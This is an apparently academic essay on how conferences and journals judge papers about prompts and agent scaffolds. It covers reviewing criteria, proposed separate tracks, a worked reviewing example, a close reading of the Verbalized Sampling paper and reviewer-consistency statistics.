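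There were exceptions when the agent could gather new information. One question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold kept repeating the question as its second search query and never found the right article in 128 runs. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. The model could already use the article, but the original scaffold had never retrieved it. This study makes a stronger case for scaffold research than another high score would, because it explains where a gain came from.

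### Credit for the search

When software writes the scaffold, the claimed contribution is the procedure that produces the prompt, rather than the prompt itself. DSPy outputs a prompt in the way that training outputs a network's weights. Khattab and colleagues want researchers to compare models on GSM8K "with program P when compiled with strategy S", so that others can repeat the whole comparison.

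A claim about a procedure is more general than a claim about one scaffold, so it needs more evidence. Authors need to repeat the whole search and compare it with a simple alternative on the same budget. For text classification, Lee and colleagues included such an alternative, which generated independent variations on the starting scaffold and kept the best. It scored at best 44.2% on the search tasks, which beat two of the three established optimisers they tested but was well below Meta-Harness at 56.7%.

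Comparing papers is harder. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of search, notes that authors have used different starting scaffolds, budgets and scoring rules. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for cheaper scaffolds, cites earlier work that found limited gains on new tasks and warned that overlap between search and test tasks can exaggerate results. Practice may be improving. *HarnessFlow* (2026) fixes the number of attempts in advance, chooses a scaffold on validation tasks and reports its score on separate test tasks.

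None of this does much to show that building a scaffold by hand is research. If a search can match months of manual tuning in a few hours, the tuning looks less like research. But Hu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both started their searches from scaffolds that people had designed, so those designers deserve some of the credit.

Some of the credit also belongs to the model that does the searching. Lee and colleagues believe that their approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved, and they tried only one such agent. But they kept that agent fixed in an ablation that varied what information it received. When it had only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, the median scaffold it proposed scored 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median only to 34.9%, while access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%. Researchers building a different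 search can use that result even if they don't need the scaffold that Meta-Harness found.

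## The view that credit depends on what a paper teaches

On a third view, a paper earns credit for general knowledge, meaning a claim that other researchers can use with models and tasks the author never tried. Critics and defenders argue about whether the author changed a prompt or trained a network, and about whether the score rose, but on this view neither decides a paper's worth. In the Meta-Harness ablation, a search program did much better with full logs than with summaries, and this result is a good candidate for such knowledge. It would have been just as informative if the resulting scaffold had scored no higher than the hand-built ones.

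Holtzman and Tan want researchers to find behaviour that was unlikely beforehand, because earlier models could not produce it, but predictable afterwards, because people can rely on it. They are explaining the purpose of exploratory prompting, not proposing a rule for conferences, but both conditions can also be used to judge a scaffold paper. An agent that gets ten attempts at each bug will usually fix more bugs than an agent that gets one, so a paper that only confirms this teaches little. A gain that appears with one model on one benchmark may be surprising, but it does not let readers predict what will happen with other models or benchmarks.

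This view is hard to apply because reviewers have to guess how far a result will generalise, usually before anyone else has tried it. They also judge with hindsight, which is a main concern of Michael Black's guide to novelty for reviewers. If changing one term in an equation makes a method work, and nobody had thought of changing it, Black counts the idea as new, however obvious it looks once explained. By the same reasoning, the prompt "let's think step by step" counts as new. But the third view also requires a paper to teach something, and somebody can be the first to add a particular sentence to a prompt without teaching anyone anything.

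### What NeurIPS asks for

Much of this view is already in written reviewing criteria. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of general papers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". It considers new insight from evaluating existing methods "equally valuable", along with demonstrated improvements in efficiency or fairness. A new combination of existing techniques can also count as original if the authors explain the reasoning behind it. That condition matters for scaffolds because many combine familiar techniques such as retries, search and self-checking.

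The criteria only partly support the third view, though. Under significance, reviewers consider whether a paper advances understanding, but also whether other people are likely to use its ideas and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work. The guidelines do not weight these questions, so they can support both a reviewer who thinks a six-point gain is enough and one who wants an explanation.

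Nobody can change a paper's contribution type after submission, so authors have to choose carefully. Two of the five types will seldom suit a scaffold paper. Theory papers rest on proofs, and concept and feasibility papers present a highly novel idea too large to validate in one paper. NeurIPS (2026) gave capsule networks, a new kind of neural network, as an example of the second type when it announced the types in April. A new way of searching for scaffolds could conceivably qualify, but a new stopping rule would not.

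Authors who choose General need well-supported claims, an honest account of weaknesses and a clear statement of how the scaffold differs from earlier ones.

Use-Inspired suits a scaffold built for particular people, such as hospital staff who match patient records to billing codes. The need has to come from users outside the NeurIPS community, and the design and measures of success have to follow from it. Authors who propose a new method should compare it with those already in common use, including ones that involve no machine learning. They may instead apply existing methods, but then they should analyse why their choices worked or failed. One of the examples in the announcement is a paper on estimating forest canopy height. Its core models were not new, but its authors analysed what was special about the data and designed a training objective to suit it. A scaffold tuned to SWE-bench Verified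 would be hard to justify as Use-Inspired, because although programmers need bugs fixed, a benchmark score does not show that the design came from their needs.

To qualify for the NeurIPS category Negative Results, a paper has to analyse why an experiment did not turn out as hoped, and its finding has to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. The guidelines give the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary, which would be rigorous and important but would not qualify because it would surprise nobody. A paper showing that one obscure scaffold does not work would also not qualify, but one showing that a popular family of scaffolds owes its gains to extra model calls could, even if it offered no remedy.

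Some studies of that kind belong in the separate Evaluations and Datasets track, which has its own review form. The NeurIPS announcement places a study of health AI there because its main focus is the experimental evaluation, even though it is use-inspired and reports negative results. The organisers reject without review any paper submitted to two tracks or under two types. The NeurIPS handbook also forbids "thin slicing", which means submitting two or more very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. This rule doesn't mention prompts, but it addresses part of the worry about papers that take little effort to produce.

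### Novelty, simplicity and record scores elsewhere

Other venues give reviewers much of the same guidance as NeurIPS. ICML has almost the same sentence about entirely new methods. It also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest or incremental paper can still get full marks for soundness. Its question about significance covers advances in "understanding, capabilities, or practice", so a useful scaffold could count even if nobody can fully explain it. ICLR comes closer to the third view. Its reviewers look for "new, relevant, impactful knowledge", which can be knowledge for practitioners, and they should not reject a paper only because it fails to match the best published results.

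ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the main conferences on natural language processing, has the most detailed advice. It calls state-of-the-art results, the best reported so far, "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution. By that standard, a scaffold paper needs more than a record score. Reviewers who think they have seen a method before must give a reference, a rule that NeurIPS shares. They should also not hold simplicity against a method, because simple methods tend to be less brittle and easier to deploy. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* (2021) had already told reviewers not to reject a paper because its method was simple or its results fell short of the best, so this guidance is not a concession to recent work on prompts.

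In the same guidance, ACL Rolling Review is also strict with prompt papers. The faults it asks reviewers to look for include presenting the best of an unknown number of trials and comparing a new method with a poorly tuned baseline, and it names prompt engineering in both cases. It also warns against overgeneralizing, for example from a few question-answering benchmarks to "reasoning", or from language models of one size to all of them. Reviewers should ask for tests on a closed model only if the result bears directly on the paper's claims. A claim that a scaffold helps two open-weight models therefore needs less evidence than a claim that it helps language models in general.

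The Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) has no novelty test. An undated version of its *Review Guidelines* lists five ways a paper can excel: empirical work, technological impact, ambition, depth of understanding, and clarity and honesty. Weakness in some of these is not an immediate reason to reject a paper, but strength in one cannot make up for being very weak in others. Well-made software that other people will build on counts as technological impact. COLM also reminds reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale computing power, which favours experiments with prompts because they can be run with little of it.

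The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) sets the lowest bar for importance. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* say it should accept a paper if convincing evidence supports the claims and at least some readers would want to know the findings, even if the contribution is modest. It should not accept papers that wrongly claim to be new or that merely re-implement an existing idea. If the evidence falls short of a claim, TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* let authors either run more experiments or claim less. TMLR judges importance afterwards, by awarding certificates to notable papers. One certificate is for reproductions of earlier work, but only those that add something substantial, such as new baselines, ablations or insights.

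NeurIPS and ICLR also differ on which earlier scaffolds a new one must be compared with. The NeurIPS handbook treats preprints and published papers alike, so a preprint posted before 1 March 2026 counted as prior work for that year's conference. ICLR doesn't require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints. New scaffolds often appear as preprints first, so the same submission could face a stronger baseline at NeurIPS than at ICLR.

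All this describes the rules, which reviewers may or may not follow.

### Proposals for separate treatment

In September 2026 Black suggested that conferences create an "AI methods" track, with little review, for papers that solve a problem with a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). This can be reconciled with Black's guide, which defends simple ideas against reviewers who want something harder, if the guide applies to simple ideas that people had and the track is for papers in which the model did most of the work. That distinction would be hard to draw. A team might solve a vision problem with an off-the-shelf model and, in the process, discover why every earlier method failed. The paper would fit the track, but its explanation would deserve a full review.

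Light review would save reviewers' time, which is the strongest practical argument for a lightly reviewed track. It would also remove the people most likely to ask for an equal-budget baseline. The track could serve as a public record of which problems frontier models can now solve, but it would be much less reliable as evidence that a particular scaffold caused the improvement.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a different addition, a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published results. In one of their examples, a paper claimed that a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, outperformed a widely used one, but its authors had tuned the older optimiser badly. The researcher who noticed said that the field would not value a publication about it, and never documented the problem outside Twitter. Anyone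 who finds an unfair baseline in a scaffold paper faces much the same choice about whether to publish the finding.

The track that Schaeffer and colleagues propose would cover more than failed reproductions. A critic might reproduce the reported score and still dispute the paper's explanation of it, which is likely with scaffolds. Reviewers would look for rigorous evidence, a substantive target and a constructive tone, and would judge significance partly by the influence of the criticised work. Schaeffer and colleagues think such papers need their own track because ordinary reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised work and occasionally have ties to it. The original authors would also need a chance to respond, which may be hard to combine with anonymous review.

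Main tracks do already publish good critiques, though sometimes years late. Schaeffer and colleagues mention an award-winning 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent publications in deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and found that many of the claimed improvements were not real. Some of those publications were six years old by then, and other researchers had been building on them. A more serious worry is that critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

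In *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop*, Chirag Shah (2025) proposes changing how people write prompts rather than where they publish. His four-phase method borrows from qualitative research, in which two people label the same material independently and refine their instructions until they mostly agree.

1. The researchers set up a working system with any reasonable prompt.
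2. At least two people settle the criteria for a good response. They apply draft criteria separately, measure how often they agree, discuss their disagreements and repeat the exercise if necessary.
3. Only then do they revise the prompt, judging its output by those criteria until it passes a chosen threshold.
4. Optionally, different people test the whole system on new data.

In one demonstration, a model rephrased questions for testing another model. Two researchers used 50 questions generated from 10 originals and took three rounds to agree on what made the new questions relevant and diverse. They set a threshold of 75%. About half of the outputs met the goal at first. After the researchers added details of the application and the criteria to the prompt, at least 80% did.

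Shah writes about labelling and generating text, and agent benchmarks already have a fixed criterion in their tests. But the order of work carries over well. An author who defines success before touching the prompt and records every revision has less room to adjust the target afterwards. The optional fourth phase should be compulsory for benchmark papers, because overfitting would show up there. Even then, the method produces a dependable prompt but not necessarily knowledge about models. Holtzman and Tan use "prompt science" differently; for them, it requires a claim that could turn out to be false.

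Scaffold authors already have one venue of their own, ACM CAIS. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has made a smaller change. Its review form has a section for "non-conventional contributions", where reviewers can credit merits that do not fit an ordinary methods or dataset paper.

### One paper under several sets of rules

Suppose a paper adds a second opinion to a coding agent. Before the agent edits anything, another call to the same model checks whether it has found the right file, and can send it back to search again. With one closed model, the score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 58% to 64%, or from 290 bugs to 320. The new scaffold fixes 70 bugs that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one fixed. Because both ran on the same bugs, the standard error of the gain depends on those 110 disagreements:

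√(110 − 30² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

A six-point gain is almost three times that, so luck in a single comparison probably doesn't explain it. But the authors do not report how many versions they tried, and the new scaffold makes twice as many model calls.

Now suppose the authors give the old scaffold the same number of calls. In one outcome, it reaches only 59%, which leaves a gain of five points. Nearly all of that gain comes from bugs whose error message points to the wrong file, which is where the authors had predicted a second opinion would mainly help. The pattern also appears with two other models and on newer bugs. In another outcome, the old scaffold reaches 63.6%, and the gain shrinks to two bugs.

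The table gives the likely verdicts if reviewers applied each set of criteria as written.

| Criteria | Six-point gain, no further tests | Gain survives and matches the prediction | Gain disappears with equal calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, General | Weak: extra calls could explain it | Strong | Possible, as insight into an existing method |
| NeurIPS, Use-Inspired | Poor fit: no particular users | Still a poor fit | Poor fit |
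| NeurIPS, Negative Results | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible, if many people rely on second opinions and the authors explain the failure |
| ICML | Low on soundness if it credits the second opinion | Strong, even with a modest gain | Sound, but significance uncertain |
| ICLR | Weak: little new knowledge | Strong | Possible: a high score is unnecessary |
| ACL Rolling Review | Weak: unfair baseline, unknown number of trials | Strong, and simplicity is no drawback | In scope, if the failure is systematic |
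| COLM | Some credit if the software is useful | Strong on understanding | Good on empirical work |
| TMLR | Acceptable if the authors claim only what they measured | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| ACM CAIS | Doubtful without an ablation | Strong | Depends on the practical lesson |
| Black's "AI methods" track | Probably published | Published, with little checking of the explanation | No new problem solved |
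| Refutations track | Does not apply | Does not apply | Only if it challenges an influential published claim |

Most established venues would prefer the paper with a tested explanation to the one that reports only a gain, although the first paper's headline number is a point lower. TMLR could accept the second paper because its authors can narrow the claim to "this scaffold scored higher with this model and twice as many calls", which is true and might interest some readers. A conference with limited places also has to decide whether that finding deserves one.

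The verdicts on the vanished gain are the least certain, because the result's value as knowledge depends partly on what other researchers already believe, which no author controls. The experiment could be an important correction if a well-known paper had promoted second opinions, but if nobody had believed in them, the result would not be surprising enough for Negative Results.

Shah's method is not in the table because it does not produce a verdict on a finished paper. If the authors had followed it during their work, they would have recorded their revisions, and reviewers could have seen how many versions came before the one that scored 64%.

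### Whether a separate track means second-class credit

Many researchers would rather publish in a conference's main track than in a separately named one, and hiring committees may well share that preference. If conferences moved scaffold papers to their own track, the papers might get published but earn less respect, and the researchers with the best results would keep submitting to the main track. The separate track would then fill up with weaker work, which would confirm its lower reputation.

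Schaeffer and colleagues take this risk seriously and insist that a refutations track should be as prestigious as the rest of the conference, partly because critiques in less prominent places attract little attention. One critique, published in the online journal *Distill*, has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes. This is weak evidence that the venue matters, since a critique would probably get fewer citations than a famous paper wherever it appeared.

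Their better evidence is the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, now called Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS created it to raise the status of neglected work, because researchers had too little incentive to publish such work in the main track, whose criteria did not suit it. The track has the same timetable and overall review process as the main track (NeurIPS, 2026), so it is not an easier route to publication. Black's track would not have that review process. If reviewers barely examine a paper, an employer learns very little from its acceptance.

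Contribution types avoid a separate label on the programme, but they can still treat papers unequally. NeurIPS sets a high bar for the significance and originality of negative results, so a careful study that removes a six-point gain may be harder to publish there than the paper that reported it. TMLR delays the distinction until after acceptance. Its reviewers can recommend a paper for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, so a modest-looking result can still reach a large conference.

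A separate track makes most sense when reviewers need to do something different, such as inspect a dataset or hear from researchers whose paper is being criticised. Scaffold papers do not obviously need different reviewing. Their reviewers have to check the baseline, the number of trials and the explanation, as they would for a new way of training a network. The case for a separate track therefore rests mainly on the number of scaffold papers, which a per-author limit on submissions would also address.

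## How prompting and agent papers have fared at machine-learning conferences

The written criteria allow prompt and scaffold papers, and the leading conferences have published them since at least 2022. Several are now among the best-known papers on language models. But people remember the accepted papers, so the famous ones don't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected.

### From worked examples to coding agents

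In 2021 the obvious way to make a language model better at school mathematics was to train it on more school mathematics. Lecture slides from Princeton University describe an attempt to do this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on GSM8K. They also report a conjecture that scoring above 80% would require 100 times as much training data.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems in the prompt with the intermediate steps written out, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. They report that with eight such examples, a model with 540 billion parameters set a record on GSM8K, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a verifier, a second model that checks candidate answers. The same large model did poorly when its examples showed only questions and answers, so size alone does not explain the result. NeurIPS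 published the paper in its main track that year.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, which replaced the worked examples with the instruction "let's think step by step", appeared at the same conference. Its acceptance suggests that reviewers had no rule against papers whose method fits on one line.

Both papers also made a claim about models. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning emerges in sufficiently large models. Other researchers could check this finding on models of different sizes, and it could have interested even a reviewer with no interest in prompts.

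The next papers were about agents. ICLR published *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2023), in which the model works in a loop like the one in the calendar example, alternating between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search. With only one or two examples in its prompt, ReAct outperformed systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

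*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues, 2023) added search. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, such as turning 1, 3, 4 and 6 into 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). Most first steps don't lead to a solution, and a model that writes its answer from left to right can't undo a bad one. Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several partial solutions and judge which look promising, and the program can go back when one fails. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with the search. NeurIPS published the paper in 2023, along with *Reflexion*, in which an agent writes notes on what went wrong and reads them before trying again.

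By 2024 the NeurIPS main track had also accepted a paper on a scaffold for repairing software. *SWE-agent* treats language model agents as a new kind of computer user with its own needs, and studies how the design of their interface affects what they do. *SWE-agent* reports solving 12.5% of SWE-bench tasks, far more than earlier systems in which the model could not interact with the code. That comparison combines two changes, because the scaffold both lets the model interact with the code and gives it a specially designed interface. The part that other scaffold builders can use is the study of interface design.

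### What the accepted papers had going for them

These papers reported gains so large that reviewers did not have to decide whether they were luck, as they would with a two-point gain. In one, a prompt with one or two examples beat trained systems by a wide margin. In another, a success rate rose from 4% to 74%. The early papers also appeared when few people knew that changing the input could improve results so much. An author who submits a new arrangement of reasoning steps today has to show what it adds to all of this earlier work.

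Holtzman and Tan also suspect that researchers treat structured prompting as a mere hack until a method has its own name and enough success to seem distant from the word "prompting". Their example is in-context learning, the name for a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

The record only partly supports this. The GitHub code for ReAct is titled "ReAct Prompting", but the paper's title refers to "reasoning and acting". *Tree of Thoughts* is presented as a framework for inference, meaning the use of a trained model, and *SWE-agent* has "agent-computer interfaces" in its title. But the chain-of-thought paper had "prompting" in its title and still reached the main track. Some of the new names also describe real differences, since a program that searches and backtracks is more than a prompt, even if every step prompts a model.

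These papers are also less independent of one another than they look, because Shunyu Yao co-wrote *ReAct*, *Tree of Thoughts* and *SWE-agent*. Even with anonymous review, a group that has learned how to present this kind of work may do better than others with equally good ideas.

The main problem with a list of successful papers is that it leaves out how many were submitted. Suppose a conference received 300 prompting papers and accepted only 10% of them, well under half its usual rate. It would still publish 30, and a few of those could become famous. The list therefore can't show whether prompting papers were accepted more or less often than other papers.

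### One prompt and an explanation for it

The anonymous ICLR version of *Verbalized Sampling*, a recent prompting paper, opens with an example of a chatbot repeating itself. Five separate requests for a joke about coffee, each in a new conversation, all produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this narrowing of a model's output mode collapse.

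*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A typical request is "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The full prompt tells the model to sample at random, either from all possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering the limit makes the answers more varied. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals.

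The paper also proposes a cause of mode collapse. After its initial training on text, a model usually goes through preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people rated highly. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text that is easy to process. If raters favour typical answers for that reason, training will push the model towards them even when other answers are just as good.

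Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to it before preference training, used as a proxy for how typical it is. The weight α measures how much raters favour typical text. The last term is noise that does not depend on the response.

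Preference training aims for a high average reward but also subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. This problem has a known solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β).

Putting the first formula into the second turns the typicality term into another power of π_ref, because exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

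π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β).

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their relative chances. That leaves only the power, which is greater than 1 whenever raters prefer typical text at all.

Suppose three equally good jokes have original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely joke has become more likely, and the other two less likely, even though all three are equally funny. If the penalty is much weaker, so that α is nine times β, the power is 10 and the most likely joke's probability rises to more than 99%.

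This explains why a model might repeat itself, but not why the new prompt should help. To explain that, Zhang and colleagues propose that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. Asked for one joke, it would give one particular joke, but asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it would give a varied set, with probabilities that resemble those in the text it first learned from. They checked this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities it gave were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. When simply asked to name a state, it kept answering California and Texas.

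### How well the explanation holds up

To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then measured how likely each response was under two models that had not gone through preference training. Raters tended to find the more likely response more helpful. The estimates of α, which measures the strength of this tendency, were 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

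That supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The estimates use the average likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so we can't simply insert 0.57 into the formula to predict how far a particular model will collapse.

Another of their experiments suggests that rater bias is only part of the cause. They asked successive versions of Tulu, an open model, for poems and scored the diversity of the output, out of a maximum of 100%. The original model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after training on people's preferences. The larger fall, of almost 25 points, therefore came before preference training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity, but their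 formula does not cover it.

Their prompt kept the score at around 30% through all these stages, so it also helped with losses that rater bias did not cause. This makes the method more useful, but it also means their proposed explanation doesn't fully account for why it works.

### The results and their limits

Zhang and colleagues tested creative writing on 100 tasks each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per task. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the lists differed. By this measure, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with an ordinary prompt.

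Every method produced the same number of responses, so none had the advantage of generating more. The tests covered closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and open models such as Llama and Qwen. Most models have a temperature setting that can make their output more random without a new prompt, so Zhang and colleagues also tried six temperatures with two models on the poem task. Their prompt gave a better balance of diversity and quality than the alternatives, and combining it with a temperature change improved the balance further.

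A more demanding comparison is with a prompt that asks for five jokes but not their probabilities. People rated how much the outputs in each pair differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). These were the average ratings.

| Task | One response per request | List of responses | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

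For poems and stories, adding probabilities increased diversity more than asking for a list did. For jokes, the plain list accounts for 1.10 of the 1.18-point rise, and the remaining 0.08 may well be chance, since the joke study used only 90 pairs. Jokes would therefore lose little variety without the probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues write that stating the distribution and its probabilities is "the key" to better diversity.

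Another limit is that the basic version of the prompt lowered the quality of the writing, as did asking for a plain list, and quality fell further in smaller models. In larger models, two more elaborate versions improved quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, although this comparison covers two pairs of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, scored the quality, and its scores may differ from a reader's.

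Zhang and colleagues tried asking for a "probability", a "percentage" and a "confidence", and used whichever wording worked best for each version of the method. This selection may have made the reported figures a little too high, but it can't explain the whole gain, because all the wordings increased diversity.

Some of the best evidence comes from tasks where variety is useful in practice. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on the questions, with worked solutions from another model. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% across three mathematics benchmarks. Training on questions from an ordinary prompt lowered the average to 30.6%, probably because the questions were too alike. Questions from a prompt for a plain list raised it to 34.3%, those from the basic version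 of the new prompt to 36.1%, and those from the best version to 37.5%. Because a better prompt produced better-trained models, it is harder to argue that only training counts as a contribution.

The method also made models more realistic when they played people deciding whether to donate to charity. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1 matched the range of real donations about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, though its language was still more complicated than the real participants'.

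### From ICLR to ICML

Zhang and colleagues posted *Verbalized Sampling* online on 1 October 2025 and a third version nine days later. They also submitted it anonymously to ICLR 2026. The paper then appeared as a poster at ICML 2026.

Conferences do not normally publish a paper that another conference has already accepted, so ICLR presumably did not accept this one. ICLR may have rejected it or its authors may have withdrawn it, but neither would show that anyone objected to it for being about a prompt. ICML's deadline for full papers was 28 January 2026, which gave the authors about four months after the first online version to revise it.

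The main claims hardly changed in that time. The abstracts of the ICLR submission and the ICML paper differ by only a few words and give the same cause, remedy and figure of 1.6 to 2.1 times. The authors may have improved the experiments or the explanation elsewhere, but the paper was still about a prompt.

In July 2026, the month of ICML, Reddit users argued over whether the paper deserved its place at the conference. Both sides can find plenty of support in the paper.

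The method takes one sentence to describe, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others had already asked models for lists of answers or asked them to state how confident they were. For jokes, asking for a list works almost as well as the new method. A reader who judges the paper by its prompt could reasonably call it a small advance.

But the paper also contains a claim about why models repeat themselves, a formula that follows from it, a test of the claim on human ratings, and comparisons across many models and tasks. Those parts would interest people who never use the prompt. They also give critics specific claims to dispute. For example, diversity falls during supervised fine-tuning, which counts against the explanation. Nobody could raise that objection to a paper that reported only a higher score. Judged by what it teaches, the paper has a good case for publication, though for a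 narrower claim than its abstract makes, namely that typical-text bias is probably one cause of mode collapse and that asking for a distribution often helps.

### Why one reversal proves little

Committees often disagree about the same paper, so even if ICLR did reject this one, the two conferences' decisions would not show that ICLR is against prompting and ICML is in favour of it.

In 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions through two separate committees to measure how consistent their decisions were. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) summarises the results: one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and a paper that the first committee rejected had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by the second.

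These two figures imply an acceptance rate. If both committees accept a share a of all papers, then as many papers must go from acceptance to rejection as go the other way:

0.5 × a = 0.15 × (1 − a), which gives a ≈ 0.23.

Out of 1,000 papers, each committee would accept about 230, but both would accept only 115 of them. The first committee would have rejected half of the papers the second accepted, so a paper's acceptance on its second attempt needs no special explanation.

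In the experiment, both committees worked for the same conference and judged the same version of each paper. When a paper moves from ICLR to ICML, the second committee has more reasons to disagree with the first, because the paper meets different reviewers, slightly different criteria and different competing papers, and its authors have had time to revise it.

Individual reviewers agree with each other even less than committee decisions might suggest. Hatzel and colleagues studied 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review and found a correlation of 0.31 between different reviewers' overall scores for the same paper, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. They cite a correlation of only 0.18 for ICLR. An earlier study of NeurIPS reviewing in 2014 found that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. A competent prompting paper is likely to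 fall in the range of quality where chance matters most.

A single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of whether a conference is prejudiced against prompting papers. Suppose an unbiased conference accepts 23% of them and a prejudiced one accepts half that share, 11.5%. The unbiased conference then rejects 77% and the prejudiced one 88.5%, so a rejection is only 1.15 times as likely at the prejudiced conference and should barely change anyone's mind. An acceptance is twice as likely at the unbiased conference, which is better evidence but still weak. Someone who knew one paper's outcomes at both conferences would still know almost nothing about the norms of either.

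### Counting the rejections

A study of many decisions would be much more informative. If the usual acceptance rate is 23%, a random sample of about 90 prompting papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a rate half as high, at the standard 5% significance level. ICLR's public reviews cover more than enough papers for this.

A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, contains ICLR 2026 submissions with their review text and ratings. It marks withdrawn papers, but a researcher would have to record which of the others were accepted and label the reviews in which a reviewer complains of mere prompting.

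Complaints about prompting would be hard to label automatically. A search for the word "prompt" would catch a review in the dataset that mentions prompt-based methods only to compare them with pruning, which removes parts of a network. It would also miss a reviewer who objected to prompting by writing that a paper had "limited technical depth". People would need to read a sample of the reviews and agree on what counts as an objection to prompting, rather than to a weak baseline or a test on one model.

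The study would also have to include withdrawn papers. Authors who see several hostile reviews have good reason to withdraw before a decision, so counting only formal rejections would leave out some of the clearest cases. ICML keeps the reviews of rejected papers private by default, so outsiders would mostly find complaints about papers that were accepted anyway.

Even a large gap in acceptance rates would not prove prejudice, because prompting papers may be weaker on average. A better test would compare prompting and training papers with similar evidence, such as an equal-budget baseline, an ablation and results on several models. If the prompting papers still did worse, their authors would have good grounds for complaint. Otherwise, reviewers would have been objecting to weak experiments, which authors can fix.

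## How reviewers use the label "LLM wrapper"

The best direct evidence on how reviewers use the word "wrapper" comes from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of the ways people use computers. HCI is a separate community from machine learning, with its own conferences and its own idea of what a paper should contribute. Its CHI conference covers the whole field, and UIST is a smaller conference on user-interface technology. Many authors at both now submit "LLM-integrated systems", meaning software that queries a language model while it runs. A little over a third of the papers at UIST 2025 described such a system, so using a model clearly does not prevent publication.

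### Eighteen authors and a handful of reviews

Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026), in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, questioned 18 researchers who had written papers about LLM-integrated systems. They invited 64 people, emailing first authors from relevant CHI and UIST papers and reaching others through social networks, Slack and word of mouth. Interviews lasted about an hour, though one professor answered by email. The median participant had reviewed ten such papers, so most could describe the review process as both author and reviewer. The interviewers did not say "wrapper" unless the participant said it first.

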